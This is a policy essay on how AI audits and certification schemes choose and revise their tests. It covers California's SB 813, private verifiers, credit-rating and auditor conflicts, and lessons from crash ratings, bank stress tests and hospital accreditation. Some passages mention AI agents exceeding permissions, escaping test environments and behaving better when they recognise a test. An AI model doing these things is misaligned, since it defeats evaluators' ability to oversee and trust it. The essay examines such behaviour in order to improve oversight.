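According to the Business Software Alliance's account of SB 813, when a lawsuit claims that an AI system caused harm, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to the action". "Relevant" would ordinarily mean that a court may consider the audit alongside other evidence and may decide that it proves little. This is much weaker protection than immunity or a presumption that the company took reasonable care.

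Even so, the rule could favour an old test. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose Larkfield can commission an audit against an identified standard, commission a better new test that no standard covers, or do both. A serious fault would cause $10 million of harm.

| Larkfield's choice | Chance of harm in a year | Chance that Larkfield pays for it | Expected payment | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
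| Recognised audit | 2% | 40% | $80,000 | $200,000 |
| New test | 1.2% | 70% | $84,000 | $120,000 |
| Both | 1.2% | 40% | $48,000 | $120,000 |

If Larkfield looks only at what it expects to pay in court, it prefers the recognised audit to the new test, a week-long trial by security testers, even though the new test prevents more harm. Adding the new test to the audit would prevent $80,000 of harm but save Larkfield only $32,000, so the company would not pay $40,000 for it. However, if a court made Larkfield pay in fewer than two thirds of cases after the new test, the new test would be cheaper than the audit.

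A court might do that, because judges do not have to treat common practice as good enough. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US federal appeals court held tug owners responsible for losses in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, even though most of the industry did not supply them. A patient's lawyer could similarly argue that Larkfield should have run a better test that was available at the time. This would be harder to argue if the better test existed only in a research paper.

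Developers also have to consider what a new test might find. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that a documented risk that a company has not fixed can hurt it more in court than a risk it never acknowledged. An old test with predictable results is unlikely to produce damaging records. A week of open-ended attacks might produce several, while a competitor that ran no such test would have none to disclose in a lawsuit.

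The strength of these effects will depend on which standards count as "identified". The alliance complains that the bill does not specify who identifies them, by what procedure, or how a court should match a standard to a particular harm. If the state identifies only long-established standards, a new test will have to pass through a standards committee before it gets this advantage in court. The old test loses much of its advantage if the state instead identifies a standard that requires current methods, as the EU's Code of Practice does. No court decision under the new law has settled this yet.

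The alliance expects the rule to push companies into buying audits to protect themselves from liability, even though the bill makes audits voluntary. It asked the legislature to state that the lack of an audit cannot by itself establish fault. Companies buying audits for protection would probably want the cheapest one that a court would recognise, which again favours established tests.

### The case for licensed private verifiers

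Supporters of private verification believe that competition can overcome much of this caution. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic called the idea "regulatory markets" in 2023. The government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private organisations to achieve it. These organisations choose their methods and compete for AI companies' business, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fail to achieve the outcome.

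Under such a system, the government might require that medical agents exceed their permissions in no more than one task in 10,000. One verifier might check this using simulated hospitals and another by monitoring real appointments. When agents learn a new way around their limits, the verifiers can change their tests the same week, because the law doesn't specify a test. A verifier with a cheaper or more accurate method should win clients.

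Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, makes this argument for the bill. In ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, he says that independent verification "keeps pace with the technology instead of freezing a single test into law". This flexibility is an advantage over a fixed list like China's. But permission alone gives verifiers no reason to change a test, and the law as enacted sets no outcome that would force them to.

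Judging verifiers by outcomes also works much better for common harms than for rare ones. Suppose the state tolerates one serious loss-of-control incident per 100 years of model use, counting each model's years separately, and a careless verifier certifies ten models that have three times that rate. Over two years, the state should expect 0.6 incidents among them, and there is a 55% chance of none (*e*^−0.6 ≈ 0.55), which would leave the careless verifier with a clean record. The state could detect a similar difference in how often chatbots give wrong doses within weeks, because they answer so many questions. For rare hazards, it would have to judge the verifiers' tests directly, and officials would again need criteria they could defend.

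The Governor of California lists Hadfield among the outside experts who advised on the state's November 2026 recommendations. The recommendations include mandatory standards and verification, so they come closer than SB 813 to testing her and Clark's idea.

### Competition and the credit-rating agencies

The policy analyst Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects competition to discourage rigour. If the state sets a minimum and developers choose their verifiers, he argues, a verifier will win business by checking only the minimum, quickly and cheaply, because extra rigour costs money and annoys the client.

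His main comparison is with credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. According to Scholl, a bank that did not get the top rating, AAA, from one agency could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government recognition, as IVOs will. But the penalties for inaccurate ratings were years away and never large enough to threaten an agency's survival, while a strict agency would have lost market share at once.

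Scholl gives no data on ratings, but a 2011 study by the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn does. It examined what happened as a third agency, Fitch, took business from the two that had dominated the market for corporate bond ratings. The older agencies' ratings went up and became worse at predicting default. This is good evidence that competition can weaken an assessment when the assessed company pays for it. It does not prove that AI auditors will behave the same way, since bond ratings differ from model evaluations in many ways.

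The risk to their reputation should make auditors somewhat more careful. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron, lost its customers after Enron collapsed. Scholl replies that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and that an accountant of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX was fined only $745,000.

He also doubts that AI buyers will demand strict criteria. People who buy buildings want a strong fire code because their own property might burn. Some AI buyers may prefer a lightly checked product with more features, because much of the harm from a failure would fall on other people. Larkfield's hospital is probably an exception, since its patients are at risk and could sue.

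Scholl objects mainly to leniency, which is not quite the same as using old tests. A lenient auditor could run a new test and overlook the failures, but would be more comfortable running an old test that nearly every product passes, because the auditor could then follow the procedure exactly and report the results honestly.

### Changing who supervises, chooses and pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues want a public body to supervise the auditors, based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to oversee auditors of listed companies. The AI version would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. They also propose accrediting auditors at several levels, with endorsements for specialities, so that an expert in biological risks would not automatically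 qualify to test hacking ability.

The paper makes two further proposals that would affect the criteria more directly. Auditors should be able to define their own metrics instead of only checking the ones a company picked, and standard contract terms should stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. The paper also proposes disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

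Such a supervisor could stop auditors from competing on leniency. Whether it would keep the tests current depends on what it inspects. If it checks only whether auditors followed the approved procedure, they will apply an old test more consistently. It would also need to look for what the procedure missed, for example by comparing audit reports with later incidents. The effect on AI is a prediction. The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, AIUC and Fathom, and some of these organizations would gain work from a larger audit industry.

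California's advisers suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. There is unusually good evidence for a related reform in pollution auditing. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published an experiment in 2013 on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors, while others were randomly assigned an auditor who was paid from a central fund and faced spot checks. The assigned auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories they audited then reduced it.

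The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from assignment alone. It supports the claim that assigned auditors are more honest, but it provides no evidence that they invent better tests, because it concerned pollutants that everyone already knew how to measure.

Scholl thinks random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests, because a verifier with a better method would get no more work than one with a worse method. The state could keep verifiers competing by giving more assignments to those that find more planted faults in a trial. They would then compete on something closer to safety, but the planted faults would have to resemble current hazards, so the state would again need its own experts.

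How evaluators are paid is a separate question from who assigns them. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pool money to pay evaluators, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic also supports the idea. Evaluators would then depend less on favourable reports for their next fee, but they could still fear losing access. To address that fear, the researchers who signed September's letter on independent evaluators ask companies to admit several groups and give each the same access as the companies' own safety staff. They also want evaluators to have full editorial control.

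One of California's recommendations, a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, might work against the others. The surcharge would help fund CalCompute, a public computing service. If it were a percentage of the fee, companies would pay a larger surcharge for a thorough audit than for a superficial one.

### The standards body that three developers are planning

The largest developers may write the criteria themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that the United States create an organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*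 quotes him as expecting industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need top experts and a lot of computing power.

The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays this report, which relied on unnamed sources and which Stan's outlet had not verified. Later reports added that the authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were still undefined.

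The companies had also not settled whether the body would only write standards or also test models, according to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, a Bengali account of the same report. The article adds that the body would turn the companies' existing safety promises into specific, testable requirements. That would help auditors who now have only vague promises to check, but the requirements could leave out hazards that none of the three companies has mentioned.

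The plan follows the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms, but FINRA is a stricter arrangement. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules, and most brokerage firms have to join. Hassabis's original proposal included federal oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes that proposal as starting with voluntary reviews that could later become a condition of selling a model. According to The Information, the three companies also wanted federal oversight until a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

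A body run by AI developers could respond to new hazards faster than almost anyone else, because their staff see incidents first and can build a test before outsiders know it is needed. But the developers' own models would have to pass that test, so they also have a reason to avoid tests that would delay a release. Both effects are predictions, and both could occur. The body might add tests quickly for hazards that the developers can already control and slowly for the rest.

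Smaller companies fear being shut out of the market, since a test that costs $5 million is a minor expense for Google but could exclude a small competitor. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere and has a commercial interest in the matter, has accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea, so Meta also appears to oppose the plan, despite its size. If only three developers accept the criteria, the auditors that the body certifies may have no reason to apply them to anyone else.

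## Certification regimes that revise their tests

Crash ratings provide the best record of what happens when an assessor replaces a test that almost every product passes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has rated cars since 1995. Euro NCAP awards up to five stars to cars sold in Europe, and the US government's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does the same in America. Makers may sell a car whatever its rating, so the ratings work only if buyers and makers take them into account.

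### The insurers' crash tests

In IIHS's original frontal test, a car hits a barrier at 40 mph with 40% of its width. Carmakers eventually adapted so well that virtually every model earned the top rating, "good". In 2009 two IIHS researchers, Brumbelow and Zuby, examined the crashes that still injured people in these cars. They found that in nearly a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured someone in the front seats, only a small part of the car's front had hit the other object (summarised in Cicchino, 2012, *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test*). A crash like this often misses the main structure that absorbs the impact.

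In 2012, IIHS introduced a crash test in which the barrier overlaps only 25% of the car's width. Two of the first 11 cars earned a good rating. Insurance Journal (2012) lists the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and the Audi A4 among the four with the lowest rating, "poor". By the middle of 2016, 13 automakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of these then earned a good rating. By March 2023, virtually every car IIHS tested earned one.

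Makers had a commercial reason to adapt. The Volvo S60 was one of the two cars rated good, and 158 Volvo dealers reported selling 41% more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before. That overstates the gain, because the week before was a poor one. Compared with the week that began on 29 July, S60 sales were up 16%, while total Volvo sales were down. A few weeks of sales are weak evidence, but buyers seem to have noticed the rating.

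Carmakers improved what IIHS measured, which at first was only the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports passenger-side crash tests of seven small SUVs that all had good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger side. In the worst, the Toyota RAV4, the crash pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin than the driver-side crash had. Holmström and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks predicts this sort of result, although IIHS had itself encouraged makers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly. IIHS added a passenger-side rating in 2017.

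Better small-overlap ratings also correspond to fewer deaths. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that drivers of cars rated "good" were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". Federal databases don't identify small-overlap crashes, so the study covered all frontal crashes, and the benefit in the crashes the test simulates is probably much larger. Drivers of cars with the next rating down, "acceptable", had an 11% lower risk than drivers of cars rated "poor", so moving from "acceptable" to "good" made little measurable difference.

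IIHS has since replaced other saturated tests. The figures below come from its own publications, including *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* (2021) and the announcement of its whiplash test (2026).

| New test | Evidence that people were still getting hurt | Good ratings on the older test | Good ratings on the new test at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-side small overlap, 2012 | Nearly a quarter of serious frontal crashes in cars with good ratings | Virtually all models | 2 of 11 |
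| Passenger-side small overlap, trial of 2016 | More than 1,600 front passengers died in frontal crashes in 2014 | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Tougher side impact, 2021 | Side impacts caused 23% of car occupants' deaths in 2019 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Whiplash, 2026 | Neck injuries led insurance claims, and claim rates differed between models with good ratings | Virtually all models by 2022 | 4 of 18 |

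In every row, injury data showed a difference between the better and worse cars that a buyer could not have seen from the older rating.

IIHS built its new whiplash test from such data. It tested the seats of 36 vehicles at three impact speeds, then looked for measurements that were associated with higher rates of injury claims. Some of the older test's measurements were still useful, and the analysis added new ones, such as how far the pelvis moves. The work took time, and because IIHS had dropped the older test in 2022, it went more than three years without a current rating for the injury that American motorists claim for most often.

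### Scheduled changes in Europe

Euro NCAP will update its protocols every three years rather than wait for a test to stop working. It calls the first update, in 2026, the largest since 2009 (Euro NCAP, 2025). The new protocols add more urban crashes with cyclists, pedestrians and motorcyclists to reflect real accident patterns. *Implementation of Equitable Occupant Protection in the Euro NCAP Consumer Rating Scheme* explains that the crash tests now cover a wider range of ages and body sizes, partly to protect older people better.

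Euro NCAP made some changes in response to consumer feedback rather than injury data. Consumers had complained about intrusive warnings, so it now also judges driver-assistance systems on the road. It rewards physical buttons for common functions because consumer feedback suggests they reduce distraction. Complaints about warnings are relevant to safety because a driver who switches off an annoying system gets no protection from it, but they are weaker evidence than injury counts.

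Euro NCAP ratings also expire. Under the *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025), a rating is valid for the rest of the current three-year period and the next two, a total of six to nine years. The carmaker must confirm every year that the car's hardware and software have not changed, or that any changes would still meet the criteria. If it does not, Euro NCAP can suspend the rating.

Carmakers know the rules in advance and can design for them. The Car Expert's *Euro NCAP sets new safety standards for 2026* reports that the first two cars tested under the new protocols, the BMW iX3 and the Zeekr 7GT, both got five stars. Two cars are too few to show that the protocols are easy, particularly since the carmakers most confident of a good result may well have gone first.

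### The slower federal stars

NHTSA made its stars harder to earn from the 2011 model year, partly by adding a new side-impact test. The Toyota Camry dropped from five stars to three in both the frontal and side ratings, according to *New NHTSA Safety Ratings Released* (2010). By 2019, however, 98% of the vehicles NHTSA tested were getting four or five stars, and the agency had not updated the programme in nearly ten years, according to *Star Safety Ratings, long helpful to car buyers, now languish* (Kulisch, 2019).

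After a federal audit in 2005, the campaign group Public Citizen complained that the government's ratings did not test how a car hits a pedestrian or what happens when its corner hits something. In late 2024, NHTSA decided to add pedestrian protection and four driver-assistance technologies to the ratings, starting with 2026 models, and set out a plan for further updates until 2033. Congress had required it to act, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice*.

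In September 2025, the month the 2026 model year began, NHTSA postponed the changes by a year. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that a group representing nearly all major carmakers had asked for the delay because the agency had not published its test procedures for pedestrian protection. The complaint was fair, since carmakers cannot prepare for a test without knowing how the agency will run it.

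NHTSA asks four questions before any update: whether there is a significant safety need, whether suitable vehicle designs exist, whether the change could improve safety, and whether there is an objective test procedure. These are sensible, but the last two favour hazards that have already been studied. Kelley Blue Book's *45 Vehicles Win Top IIHS Safety Award* reports that NHTSA must follow a lengthy policy process and take comments from industry, while IIHS can change its criteria more easily. IIHS took three years to move from its injury study to a small-overlap test, and NHTSA took almost 20 years to act on Public Citizen's complaint about pedestrians.

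Industry sometimes favours regular updates over delay. In December 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), a carmakers' association, asked NHTSA to set a schedule for updating the agency's testing programme. Carmakers plan cars years ahead, so they benefit from knowing when the test will change. The association may not have wanted stricter tests, since it also asked that the programme fit the agency's "deregulatory priorities".

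### Bank stress tests and secret models

Every year the US Federal Reserve writes a new scenario for an imaginary recession, with figures for things like unemployment and house prices, and uses models to estimate how much each large bank would lose. A bank with larger estimated losses has to hold a larger "stress capital buffer", which is money it can lose before it is in danger of failing. Because the scenario changes, a bank cannot prepare for just one kind of recession.

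For years the Fed kept the details of its stress-test models to itself. In October 2025 it proposed to publish the models each year and take comments on the scenarios and on any material changes to the models. Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability* explains that business groups had sued, arguing that the secrecy broke the law on how federal agencies make rules. According to Orrick (2025), the Fed's announcement cited avoiding litigation as a motive. The Board voted six to one for the proposal. Michael Barr, who used to lead its supervision of banks, voted against it.

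The banks have a reasonable case for publishing the model, because the result determines how much capital they must hold and outsiders who can read the model may find mistakes in it. But a bank that knows the model can also reduce its estimated loss without becoming safer. Suppose a bank has lent $50 billion against commercial property and $50 billion to companies, and the published model assumes losses of 10% on property loans and 4% on company loans. The estimated loss is $7 billion. If the bank moves $30 billion from property to companies, the estimate falls to $5.2 billion. If the next recession then reverses the two loss rates, the bank loses $8.8 billion rather than the $7 billion it would have lost without the move.

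Public comment also takes time. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Federal Reserve Capital Stress Testing* (2025) describes a proposed calendar in which the Fed publishes draft scenarios by 15 October and final ones by 15 February. A danger that became apparent in January would probably come too late for that year's test, unless the Fed added something nobody had commented on. The first round drew five comments, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*, and the final scenarios were much like the draft. Federal Reserve (2026) adds that the Board left existing buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could first revise its models in response to comments.

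### Medical laboratories and a list from 1992

American medical laboratories must take part in proficiency testing. An approved programme sends them samples without disclosing their contents and checks whether each laboratory measures the amount of a given substance correctly. The samples are new every time, so a laboratory cannot memorise the answers. Nearly 36,000 laboratories are enrolled, according to Medical Laboratory Observer's *Rule updates proficiency testing requirements for CLIA laboratories* (2022).

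The government set the list of substances for proficiency testing in 1992 and did not substantially revise it until 2022. By then doctors routinely used tests for troponin, which shows heart damage, and haemoglobin A1c, which shows how well a patient's diabetes is under control. The Federal Register's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) notes that neither test was routine before 1992. Laboratories still had to check the accuracy of tests for substances that were not on the list, but they could choose how.

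The revision itself was slow. The government proposed it in February 2019, adopted it in July 2022 and put most of it into effect in July 2024. CDC's *CLIA Proficiency Testing Final Rule* explains that the final two years gave the programmes time to produce new samples and the laboratories time to sign up for them. A regulator would have needed some of that time even if it had noticed troponin testing as soon as it became routine.

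An AI scheme could make the same mistake by replacing all its questions every month but never adding a new hazard to the test. The test would look current and no model would have memorised it, but the scheme could go decades without testing whether an agent stays within its permissions.

### Hospitals and the missing effect on deaths

The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, is a certification body in ISO's vocabulary. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa, Feyman et al., 2018) compared patient outcomes at 3,337 accredited hospitals with those at 1,063 hospitals that state agencies had reviewed instead. *Patient Outcomes No Better For Joint Commission–Accredited Hospitals Than Peers* (Commins, 2018) reports that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, and that 30-day readmissions for 15 common conditions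 were only slightly lower at accredited hospitals. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by other organizations.

The study does not show that accreditation is useless. The hospitals in the comparison group had also passed a review, so the comparison gives little evidence about what would happen without any inspection. Hospitals also choose whether to seek accreditation, and the two groups may differ in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objects that researchers should look at the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve. This is a fair objection, because a standard on fire doors, for example, will rarely affect deaths from pneumonia. He also cites a count of 170 published articles, 79% of which favoured accreditation or certification, but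 that count gives a weak study as much weight as a strong one, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined admissions at 1,984 hospitals around the Joint Commission's unannounced inspections. Patients admitted during an inspection week were slightly less likely to die than those admitted in the weeks before and after. Staff knew once the inspectors had arrived, and they presumably took more care. Evaluators face the same problem when an AI model recognises a test and behaves better during it.

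The Joint Commission cut about 400 requirements beginning in 2023 and announced in June 2025 that it would remove another 714 from its hospital programme, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission to cut more than 700 hospital standards in accreditation overhaul*. Katten's *The Joint Commission's 2025 Accreditation Overhaul* says the Commission reviewed every standard for redundancy, practicality, relevance and obsolescence. Removing old criteria can free inspectors' time for new hazards. However, the American Hospital Association told its members that the core substance "remains largely intact", and Arnett, in *What HTM Needs to Know About Joint Commission's New Accreditation Model*, reports that inspectors will work as before. The overhaul seems to simplify the standards without changing the Commission's view of what endangers patients.

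### Which of these devices AI could use

#### Review dates and expiry

A fixed review date requires a published timetable and staff to carry out the review. It also suits companies, because they can plan for it. Some AI schemes have or claim to have a review interval, and California's SB 813 requires regular reviews without setting an interval. Euro NCAP's three-year interval could work for an AI scheme's requirements but not for its test tasks, because METR's enlarged task set lasted just over three months.

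If certificates expire, holders eventually have to pass the revised test to stay certified, so the assessor needs enough capacity to retest everyone. Singapore's testers have to renew every year, but few of the schemes that assess AI products publish an end date. These schemes could easily copy Euro NCAP's annual check on software. A scheme could require Larkfield to declare each year, or each month, whether the model underneath its chatbot had changed, and withdraw its certificate if it did not answer.

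#### Unseen tests and products from the shop

A secret test needs writers who keep producing new material and assessors who can keep it secret. AI evaluators have private test sets, but if the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer receives every question the evaluator asks. Medical laboratories' examiners do not face this difficulty. A scheme would need a contract that stops the developer from keeping the questions or training on them, or it would have to retire each question after one test.

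A public authority may also have to reveal more about its tests than a private one. The Fed's critics relied on a law about federal rule-making, which does not apply to IIHS. If a state makes AI certification compulsory, developers will probably demand to see the tests, and a court may agree. The state could publish the method and a few examples while keeping the actual tasks secret.

IIHS also buys the cars for crash tests at its own facility from dealers, according to its *About our tests*, so a maker cannot send it a specially strengthened one. An AI evaluator could similarly open an ordinary account and test the version that customers use. This doesn't work before a model goes on sale, which is when a test for severe hazards matters most.

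#### Dated and undated references

A scheme that refers to another body's standard can use a dated reference, which applies only the edition it names, or an undated one, which automatically applies the latest edition. A dated reference can leave a scheme using an older edition. For example, the federal rules for American hospitals incorporate two fire-safety codes whose publisher issues new editions about every three years, and in 2016 the government adopted the 2012 editions. Federal rules can only incorporate an edition that the government has approved, so officials have to act to adopt each new one.

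An undated reference, which points to the latest version of a standard, avoids this delay but gives the body that writes the standard control over the criteria. If California's criteria required compliance with the latest standard from the body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning, those companies could change what the state requires. The EU's Code of Practice avoids both problems by requiring "state of the art" methods instead of citing a document.

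#### Money from someone who pays for the harm

IIHS can run a test that no carmaker asked for because insurers fund it, and insurers save money when fewer people get hurt. IIHS can also use their claims records to identify hazards. The nearest AI equivalent may be the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), but insurers do not yet have decades of claims about AI agents to learn from. Government institutes such as Britain's AISI also have their own funds, but they depend on developers for access, whereas IIHS can buy the cars it tests.

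#### Incident data and an outcome to check scores against

Incident data can prompt a test's revision only if someone collects the data and someone else is required to respond. Collection of AI incident data has begun, and the EU's Code can require a provider to update its risk report after a serious incident. But these duties fall on developers, and no law yet requires the owner of a certification scheme to change a test because of an incident.

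IIHS could also match injury records to each car's score, and AI has almost no comparable records. Researchers used them to show that a good rating meant fewer deaths, and could notice when good ratings no longer separated safe cars from less safe ones. The equivalent for AI would need to record what went wrong, which product and version was involved, and how much people used that version. Most public collections of AI incidents record only what went wrong, and often incompletely. Without usage data, researchers can't tell whether a product with 20 reported incidents is more dangerous than one with five or just more widely used.

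The better a test predicts incidents, the fewer incidents researchers need to confirm that it does. If products that pass and products that fail get equal use, and passing goes with a 12% lower incident rate, as a good small-overlap crash rating does, researchers would need about 1,900 incidents for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If passing halved the rate, they would need about 75. Wrong doses from medical chatbots could reach those numbers quickly, but there are only dozens of known cases of agents escaping their test environments, and nobody has comparable scores for the models involved.

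Counting near misses would add to these numbers. An agent that attempts a forbidden action and is blocked has harmed nobody, but it has shown a tendency that a test ought to predict. Researchers would still have to check that near misses and serious incidents have the same causes. They would also have to work quickly. The small-overlap study used nine years of crashes, during which the cars stayed on the road unchanged, and few AI models remain in use for that long.

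AI schemes could also repeat a problem seen in the hospital study. Hospitals keep good records of deaths, but researchers still disagree about whether accreditation saves lives, partly because nobody had agreed beforehand which outcomes it should improve. The owner of an AI scheme could avoid some of this disagreement by naming the outcome when it adopts the test, for example the number of bookings per 10,000 in which an agent exceeds its permissions.

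### The costs of revising quickly

The Renault Zoe shows how revising a test makes scores harder to compare. It got five stars from Euro NCAP in 2013 and none in 2021. Renault pointed out that the protocol had changed five times in between, and that a car with the same equipment can lose up to two stars with each change, according to Honest John's *Renault Zoe given zero-star rating in latest Euro NCAP test* (2021). But the car had also changed. Which?'s *Popular small electric car gets zero stars for poor protection* reports that Euro NCAP considered the new side airbag worse than the old one. Buyers could not tell from the stars alone how much of the drop came from changes to the test.

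After revising its side test, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published the old and new ratings together until 2023. This at least showed buyers that the cars had not suddenly become more dangerous.

Changing tests also make planning harder for the companies that have to pass them. The Fed proposed averaging two years of stress-test results because banks disliked how much their capital requirements moved. If a bank's results imply a buffer of 3% one year and 5% the next, it would hold 4%. Averaging makes planning easier, but if the increase reflects a real new danger, the bank is short of capital for a year. An AI scheme that phased in a new test over two years would similarly leave customers exposed, and the models might change several times before the test fully applied.

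Frequent test changes probably hurt smaller companies most. If Larkfield has to rebuild its test environment every quarter, it may have to cut safety work that certificates don't measure, or leave the market to bigger competitors.

Quick revision can also lead assessors to chase whatever is in the news. IIHS's first small-overlap results appeared in 2,550 American broadcasts, so a rating body that wants publicity has some reason to look for dramatic crashes. Its injury records seem to have helped IIHS avoid this. Whiplash isn't dramatic to watch, but IIHS built a test for it because the claims were so common. An AI scheme without such records has less protection. After the summer of 2026, it could easily put most of its effort into escaping agents and neglect a chatbot that gives wrong doses every day without attracting attention. It could also drop the escape test once the headlines stop,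 even though the models have become better at escaping.
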